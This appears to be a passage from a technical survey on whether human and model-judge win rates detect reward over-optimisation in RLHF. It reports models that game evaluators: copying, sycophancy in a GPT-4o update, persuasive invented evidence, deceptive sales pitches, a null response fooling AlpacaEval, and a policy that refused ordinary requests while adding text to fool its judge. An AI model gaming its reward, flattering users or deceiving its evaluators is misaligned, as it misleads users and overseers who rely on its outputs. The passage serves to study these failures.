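A person comparing two responses can notice a missed point or a page of padding that perplexity would not detect. Human win rates are also closer to gold reward, since both come from people's judgements. In at least one experiment, they clearly showed over-optimisation. However, win rates measure only what judges prefer in the time available, so they can keep rising after a policy has learned to please or persuade the judges.

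### A rise and fall that labellers noticed

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty. Weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, for example, gave KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, and the most heavily optimised policy reached about 250. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for the same posts.

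The team compared human win rates with those predicted from the reward model's scores. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, win rates fell below the predictions, and eventually the scores became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

The task suited human judges because a summary had at most 48 tokens and labellers could check it against a single post. The labellers were also unusually well prepared. During paid training, they saw which summaries the researchers had chosen and why, and the team kept only labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, a step that exposes unclear writing. In the project's main evaluations, they agreed with the researchers 73% of the time and with one another equally often.

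The opponent never changed, so any change in win rate had to come from the policy or the labellers. To check the labellers, the team included comparisons between a supervised model and the human-written summaries in most batches. The supervised model's win rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the labellers' standards had not drifted.

Measuring many policies also mattered, because a single win rate of 55% could belong to a policy that is still improving or to one well past its peak. The far end of the curve was an easy test, since the summaries at 250 nats were full of misspellings and stock phrases.

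### How many comparisons does it take?

A smaller decline is harder to detect, because each comparison yields only a win, a loss or a tie. Suppose that one checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) has a true win rate of $p_1$ against a fixed opponent and a later one has $p_2$. Leaving out ties, the number of comparisons needed for each checkpoint is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

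The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the checkpoints are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square in the denominator makes small differences expensive:

| True win rates | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 65% and 50% | 170 |
| 65% and 60% | 1,470 |
| 65% and 63% | 9,000 |
| 65% and 64% | 36,000 |

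Detecting the start of a decline takes more human comparisons than detecting a collapse, because quality changes little between checkpoints near the peak.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly is more efficient. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a policy that beats the fixed opponent 65% of the time should beat one with a 60% win rate in about 55% of direct comparisons. Detecting that lead takes about 700 comparisons in total, instead of 2,940. But a direct comparison doesn't show whether either checkpoint is any good.

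Picking the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the peak win rate. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 65% and each is measured with 500 comparisons, each estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the highest will be about 68% on average. When the developer measures that checkpoint again, its measured win rate will probably drop, which could look like a real decline.

Collecting more human judgements to estimate a win rate doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on Reddit posts, a policy trained on 60,000 comparisons beat one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. Each figure came from 1,024 posts with three labellers per post, so sampling error is only about 1.5 points. The team attributed this pattern to noise, and elsewhere described randomness across training runs as the largest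 source of variance.

Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss is. A slightly dull answer and a dangerous piece of medical advice each count as one loss. If a policy gives a seriously harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 1,470 comparisons has a 23% chance of including no such answers. One such answer would lower the win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Judges who prefer copying

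A large sample does not help if the judges reward the wrong thing. Judges preferred the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' policies to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The team found these results worrying because the policies had learned to do little but copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Simply copying the source's first three sentences beat the human-written summaries by similar margins, and beat the trained policies 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

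Copying does have an advantage in accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but these did not mention copying, so a preference for copied sentences was partly reasonable.

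The researchers didn't think accuracy alone explained why copied text beat summaries written by people. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is quick to do. The same company's labellers provided both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, so the policy would have learned to satisfy any such shortcut, and the evaluation would have counted this as success.

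Later work by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the labellers were partly right. Their own labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating the copied sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the summary 5.54. The researchers reviewed the 20 of 143 cases where labellers most strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were weak, so a win against them was little evidence of quality.

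That explanation doesn't apply to Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly on them with their labellers, although it had won 97% of comparisons with Ziegler and colleagues' labellers. The two projects filtered the posts differently, but the difference in results makes it more likely that hurried checking had inflated the earlier win rates.

### Convincing wrong answers

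Persuasive errors are harder to spot than copying, which is easy to see once someone looks for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. People judged single answers on tasks with known correct answers, so the study measured approval rather than a win rate.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges earned more for correct verdicts.

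The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model based on human verdicts on similar arguments and with one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

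| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

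The evaluators worked just as hard on the answers written after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. But the wrong answers had become harder to fault. Before RLHF, the model might argue for one option and end up defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence included plausible statistics. Its faulty programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied on running a few tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the easily faulted program that the model had written before RLHF passed 58.3%.

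A critique has since cast doubt on how the models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. A policy trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

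Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, but used a newer model with room for the full story and gave the story to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy barely improved, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two cases. They did find that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

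The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least at the rates in the table. It weakens the finding about judges much less, because they had the whole passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers. Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. If a reward favours convincing arguments whether or not they are true, approval from hurried judges will not reveal the problem.

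### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar experience outside the laboratory with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update passed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable responses.

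Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The results were favourable, as were those of most of the automatic tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like the model, and began withdrawing it three days later.

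The trial had the same weakness as Ziegler and colleagues' evaluation, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a training reward and as a measure of success. The trial was also short, and a user may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

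People did find the fault in the end. The testers had sensed it, and OpenAI recognised it within days from early use and users' feedback. These people could describe the problem in their own words, whereas the trial recorded reactions only as ratings and preferences. OpenAI has since said it will give such qualitative warnings more weight and block a launch over them even when user trials look good.

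### Choosing winners on a public leaderboard

The best-known human win rates come from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Models face different opponents, so the site computes Bradley–Terry ratings from all the votes instead of averaging win rates. A 100-point lead in these ratings corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

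*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about 2 million of these contests. It reports that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and were then free to publish only the best result. Meta had 27 versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Choosing a model this way is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. The winner's score is due partly to luck and partly to whatever voters like.

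The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could produce an effect of about this size. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%.

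Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, though the paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulated versions also differ in how much voters really like them, so luck accounts for only part of the gain. Arena regards finding the version that voters prefer as a proper use of the site, but Singh and colleagues worry that companies will fit their models to Arena's voters at the expense of quality elsewhere.

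To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. A 17-point gap amounts to a win rate of 52.4% for the higher-scoring copy. The experiment is better evidence that neighbouring ranks mean little than that private testing greatly inflates scores.

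Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes from after the release. New votes will remove the effect of luck from a score, but a model with a trait that voters like will keep that advantage.

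Llama 4 shows how large that advantage may be. A version called Maverick reached second place with a score of 1417, but the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this was an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. He quoted the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version later entered at 32nd place, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version may have been better in some ways that matter, but developers could learn little from its high rank about the model they could download.

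### Correcting for length, formatting and tone

If judges like long answers, a statistical correction can estimate how a model would do without that advantage. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model to their human comparisons that predicted each choice from the two policies involved and the lengths of their summaries. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}.$$

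Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two policies, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length on the choice. Setting $z$ to zero gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length.

This correction lowered the RLHF policies' win rates by about 5 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, where the formula adds effects together, length accounted for about a quarter of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's lead over the human-written summaries, and about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised model of the same size.

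The correction was fairly safe here because every human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, so the data contained many pairs of similar length. On news articles, the RLHF policies' summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, and so little overlap in length made the comparison harder.

Chatbot Arena later adopted the same approach. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added each answer's length and its counts of headings, lists and bold phrases to the site's ranking formula. They divided the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Length had by far the largest effect. In the adjusted ranking, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5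 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Tone also affects votes. In 2025 Arena used a language model to classify the tone of each answer, and also counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Correcting for both style and tone lowered the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

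These corrections can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and correcting for length then penalises real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the effects of length and quality would require randomised trials. A correction also covers only the features that someone thought to include. With the site's style control switched on, the experimental Llama 4 fell only from second place to fifth, The Decoder reported. Formatting and length therefore explain little of the gap between the experimental version and the released one, which ranked 32nd.

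Correcting a win rate for length, tone and formatting does not account for whether the answers are true. A policy that has learned to invent convincing statistics may write answers that match honest ones on all three, and the invented statistics will still raise its corrected win rate.

### Which exploits do people catch?

People are good at catching faults they can spot just by reading. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A judge can see a misspelling at once, but has to know or look up the right date to notice a false one.

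The difficulty of checking explains much of the other evidence too. Labellers rejected Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries, and readers would also notice a sentence repeated ten times. Wen and colleagues' judges did not have enough time to expose invented evidence. Flattery and a cheerful tone are different, because judges may notice these exploits and vote for them anyway, so extra time would not necessarily change the verdict. Length falls in between, because people like added detail up to a point but will also choose a well-shortened summary over the original.

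Even careful labellers sometimes trade accuracy for other qualities. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly said that the writer had doubts about trying on dresses, but it covered more of the post. The other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. A win rate would count the inaccurate summary as the winner without recording its error. The researchers picked this example for its difficulty, so it doesn't show how often labellers make such choices.

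Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. That example is more persuasive than the 52% figure, which depends on Surge AI's own reviewers being right and comes from a company that profits if people think casual voters are unreliable.

Asking labellers separate questions can reveal some of what a single preference hides. Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality on scales from 1 to 7. The RLHF policies did better than the supervised models on all four, with the clearest gain in coverage. For claims that labellers can't verify quickly, a developer could have experts check a random sample of responses from each checkpoint, with no time limit. If the win rate rises while the share of accurate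 answers in that sample falls, the policy is probably learning to persuade labellers.

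## Do win rates judged by a language model reveal it?

Detecting a drop in win rate from 65% to 64% takes about 36,000 comparisons per checkpoint. Human comparisons on that scale would be very expensive, so developers use a language model for most comparisons during training. A model judge can recognise incoherent text, but it also has biases. If the reward model shares them, the judged win rate can keep rising while quality falls.

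### How a model judge works

A model judge receives instructions, a user's request and two responses, and outputs either a verdict or the probability that one response is better. The instructions usually list what to look for, such as accuracy and coverage.

The order of the responses can affect the verdict. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A policy whose responses always come first would then have a win rate of 60% instead of 50%. Developers can randomise the order, which cancels the bias on average, or have the judge compare each pair twice with the order swapped. The second method doubles the number of calls to the judge but shows which verdicts depend on the order. Developers can then count those pairs as ties.

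*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists cost and speed as the advantages of model judges over people. It also cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. People agreed with one another about as often. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a figure of 81% from the same work, excluding ties.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gives more recent figures. People and two current models compared 150 pairs of research ideas, and each model was shown every pair in both orders. The last column counts every comparison in which the two judges did not pick opposite winners.

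| Who is compared | Same verdict | No opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and a person | 63.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and a person | 65.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 93.3% |

Most disagreements involved a tie, and the models contradicted people no more often than people contradicted each other. The 44% for two people has a margin of error of 14 points either way. The models agreed with each other much more often than with a person, which could mean that both judge well or that they share tastes that people lack.

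### Two runs that a judge caught

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments with open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 compared the final policies' summaries with the human-written ones, shown in random order. It preferred the summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy nearly 80% of the time.

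Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs did not follow this pattern. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and received higher rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had begun to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

The judge was clearly useful, because a developer who watched only the reward would have chosen these runs. But the fault was obvious, and perplexity would probably have revealed it too. Huang and colleagues also judged only the final checkpoints, so their results don't show whether GPT-3.5 win rates would have revealed the start of the decline. Repeated measurements can show a turning point, as Rafailov and colleagues found using GPT-4 as the judge.

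The judge, GPT-3.5, also had different preferences from the reward model. On the same preference data, it agreed with the 1-billion-parameter reward models only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. The 40% figure is odd, because those small reward models matched human labellers' choices 63% of the time. If that figure is right, the judge was unlikely to favour the same exploits as the reward model.

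The policies trained with reinforcement learning beat the supervised models at every summary length, but their win rates also rose with length. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5's judgments were biased towards length.

### Length bias in AlpacaEval

Results from AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, showed how strongly a judge can favour longer answers. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 requests. For each request, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

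*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's answers under different prompts with its own standard answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The benchmark's designers had originally left length uncorrected because people in their data showed a similar bias towards longer answers, but developers competing on the leaderboard could exploit the judge's bias much further.

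The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\!\frac{L_m-L_b}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The first term is the general difference in strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of length. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra length has less and less effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of request $x$, which may affect the two models differently.

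Dubois and colleagues first use all the models on the leaderboard to estimate each request's difficulty. They then fit the other parameters for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for every request and average the results.

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a first term of −0.2, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If $\phi$ is 1 and the third term is zero, the length term adds 0.76 and the uncorrected win rate is 64%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 45%, which turns an apparent win into a loss.

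The correction narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although Arena's voters also like long answers.

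A developer can still manipulate the corrected score. If the developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the regression may attribute the losses to their shortness and predict that longer answers would have won. Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that merely asking one model for shorter or longer answers varied its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

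### Winning without answering

Length is only one way to sway a judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same response to every request. The null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and did similarly well on two other tests with model judges.

The response was useless to every user, so the judge's verdict did not reflect its quality. The result shows that a high win rate, even after correction for length, doesn't guarantee that the responses address the requests. However, people designed this response to fool the judge, so the result doesn't show that a policy would find such a response in ordinary training.

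### Winning over a simulated audience

A policy can also win a judge's approval with believable but false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of this audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

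They then compared each trained model's messages with the original model's on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. "Sales" and "vote share" are the trained model's win rates with the simulated audience, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o separately checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The full results are:

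| Task | Model and training signal | Win rate above 50% (points) | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, choices | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, choices and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama, choices | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
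| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, choices | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen, choices and comments | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |

The 14% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,000. These percentages average three runs of GPT-4o's check, two of which flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The evidence from this training run is therefore very weak. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its win rate barely moved, so deception was not simply a trade-off for a higher win rate.

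The election results are more consistent across models, but they depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou used age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies, disinformation did not rise on average, though misleading sales claims still did.

In a separate test, people preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained on choices and comments in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, nearly the same as its win rate with the simulated audience. Neither win rate revealed that some pitches contained invented details. One pitch, for example, gave a watch case a phone-style "silicone" material that its description never mentioned. Readers were unlikely to spot such a claim without the original description.

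### When the judge shares the reward model's errors

GPT-4o-mini chose El and Zou's training examples and judged the results, so any quirk in its preferences raised both the training signal and the win rate. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based on a language model's preferences inherits that model's blind spots. If a developer evaluates the policy with the same model, or a different model with similar preferences, the evaluation has those blind spots too.

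The earlier calculation for random errors shows how much this matters. Let quality be $X$, the reward model's error $Z$ and the judge's error $U$, all normally distributed with a variance of 1. Quality is independent of both errors, which have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If optimisation raises the proxy reward $X+Z$ by $s$, the expected changes are

$$\text{quality: } \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{judge's score } X+U\text{: } \frac{(1+\rho)\,s}{2}.$$

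When the proxy reward rises by 4, quality rises by 2. If the judge's errors are independent of the proxy's, they average out over many comparisons, and the gain measured by the judge is also 2 on average. Errors shared with the proxy don't average out, so the measured gain is 3 when the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.5, and the full 4 when it is 1.

Shared errors can also hide a decline. Suppose that between two checkpoints a policy starts to invent statistics. Its quality falls by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the reward model adds 2 points for the statistics, so the proxy reward rises by 1.5. If the judge adds a fraction $c$ of the same bonus, the later checkpoint's win rate against the earlier one is $\sigma(2c-0.5)$:

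| Share of the reward model's bonus that the judge adds | Later checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 82% |

Win rates don't show the decline in quality when the judge shares a quarter of the reward model's error, and they wrongly show a clear improvement when it shares half. Running 36,000 comparisons would measure the 62% win rate more precisely but wouldn't correct the bias from the shared error.

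Current judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better response was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

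Adding judges therefore helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The three judges count as 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families counted as 2.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

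These studies measure correlations between judges, so they don't directly show how many errors a judge shares with a reward model. But many reward models are built from language models similar to the judges, or trained on such models' preference labels, so there is little reason to assume that judges and reward models make independent errors.

### Would a stronger or different judge help?

One answer is to check the policy with a judge that is stronger than the reward model, comes from another developer or follows a detailed rubric. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

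The stronger "gold" judge revealed the over-optimisation when the smaller judges used for training gave scores without reasoning first. Most policies eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either, although they raised the training judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

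The check failed when the smaller judges reasoned before scoring. The gold judge's scores then kept rising, but one Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the judge to treat refusing as correct. It did so in all 100 responses the researchers inspected.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test with different requests, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. That ranked an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The policy did much worse on the test's harder requests, and policies trained from two other models did not transfer as well. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so a judge from another company might have been harder to fool.

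The policies that deceived the gold judge had been trained with smaller judges that copied its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter judges without that reasoning, their agreement with the gold judge was almost the same (85.1 instead of 85.9), but the resulting policies did not deceive the gold judge. This suggests that imitating the reasoning passed on weaknesses that the agreement score did not measure.

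Changing provider may not make a judge much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google alone. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a clearer benefit on product data, with correlations of 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within them.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a low average correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 judges was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, slightly less often than the three leading judges alone, at 93.3%. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate. A weak judge can still give a useful warning if its verdict on a policy starts to differ from the stronger judge's.

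Rubrics help most when they replace a general preference with a question that has a checkable answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge deciding whether a response broke a specific rule agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, the correlation between judges and people was 88% of the correlation between people. The figure was only 66% for hallucinations and 58% for language quality, although the judges agreed with each other on both about as much as people did.

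In El and Zou's study, the simulated audience chose the pitch it preferred, and GPT-4o separately compared each pitch with the product description to look for misleading claims. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human annotations in 18 of 20 sales examples. Such a check covers only the faults that someone thought to include, and it may miss even those. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the refusal trick, but the judge still gave high scores to responses that used it.

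## What else can detect it during training?

Perplexity misses exploits that read well, and a judge may favour them. Other checks compare the proxy reward with a second reward model's scores, examine activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes), or test which goals a policy has learned to pursue. Researchers have tried most activation-based checks on models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, usually with exploits they already knew about.

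### A reward model kept out of training

A developer can keep a second reward model that the policy never trains against, and use both models to score a sample of responses from each checkpoint. Reward models differ in their zero point and spread, so the scores first need a common scale. One way is to take each reward model's scores on the reference model's responses, then measure later scores as the number of standard deviations from that mean. The check requires one extra scoring pass per response and no human labels.

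A growing gap between the two averages doesn't by itself show over-optimisation. In the earlier model of random errors, a rise of $s$ in the proxy reward raises the held-out score by $(1+\rho)s/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two reward models' errors, so

$$\text{gap} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,s}{2}.$$

If the proxy and the held-out model have independent errors, the gap between their scores is half the proxy's gain from the first step of training onward, even while quality is improving. A fall in the held-out score is a much stronger warning. If the two models share most of their errors, there may be neither a gap nor a fall, so the held-out model should be trained on different comparisons and preferably built on a different base model. Even then it can fail. Liu and colleagues trained a policy only against a smaller judge, and it still learned to fool gpt-oss-120b.

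Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced the gap to a single number. They ran best-of-n on maths problems with 14 public reward models, choosing from up to 1,024 answers, or 5.9 nats. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy reward $g$ and the gold reward $f$. As gold they used either the strongest available reward model or the correctness of the chosen answer. Their measure is

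$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

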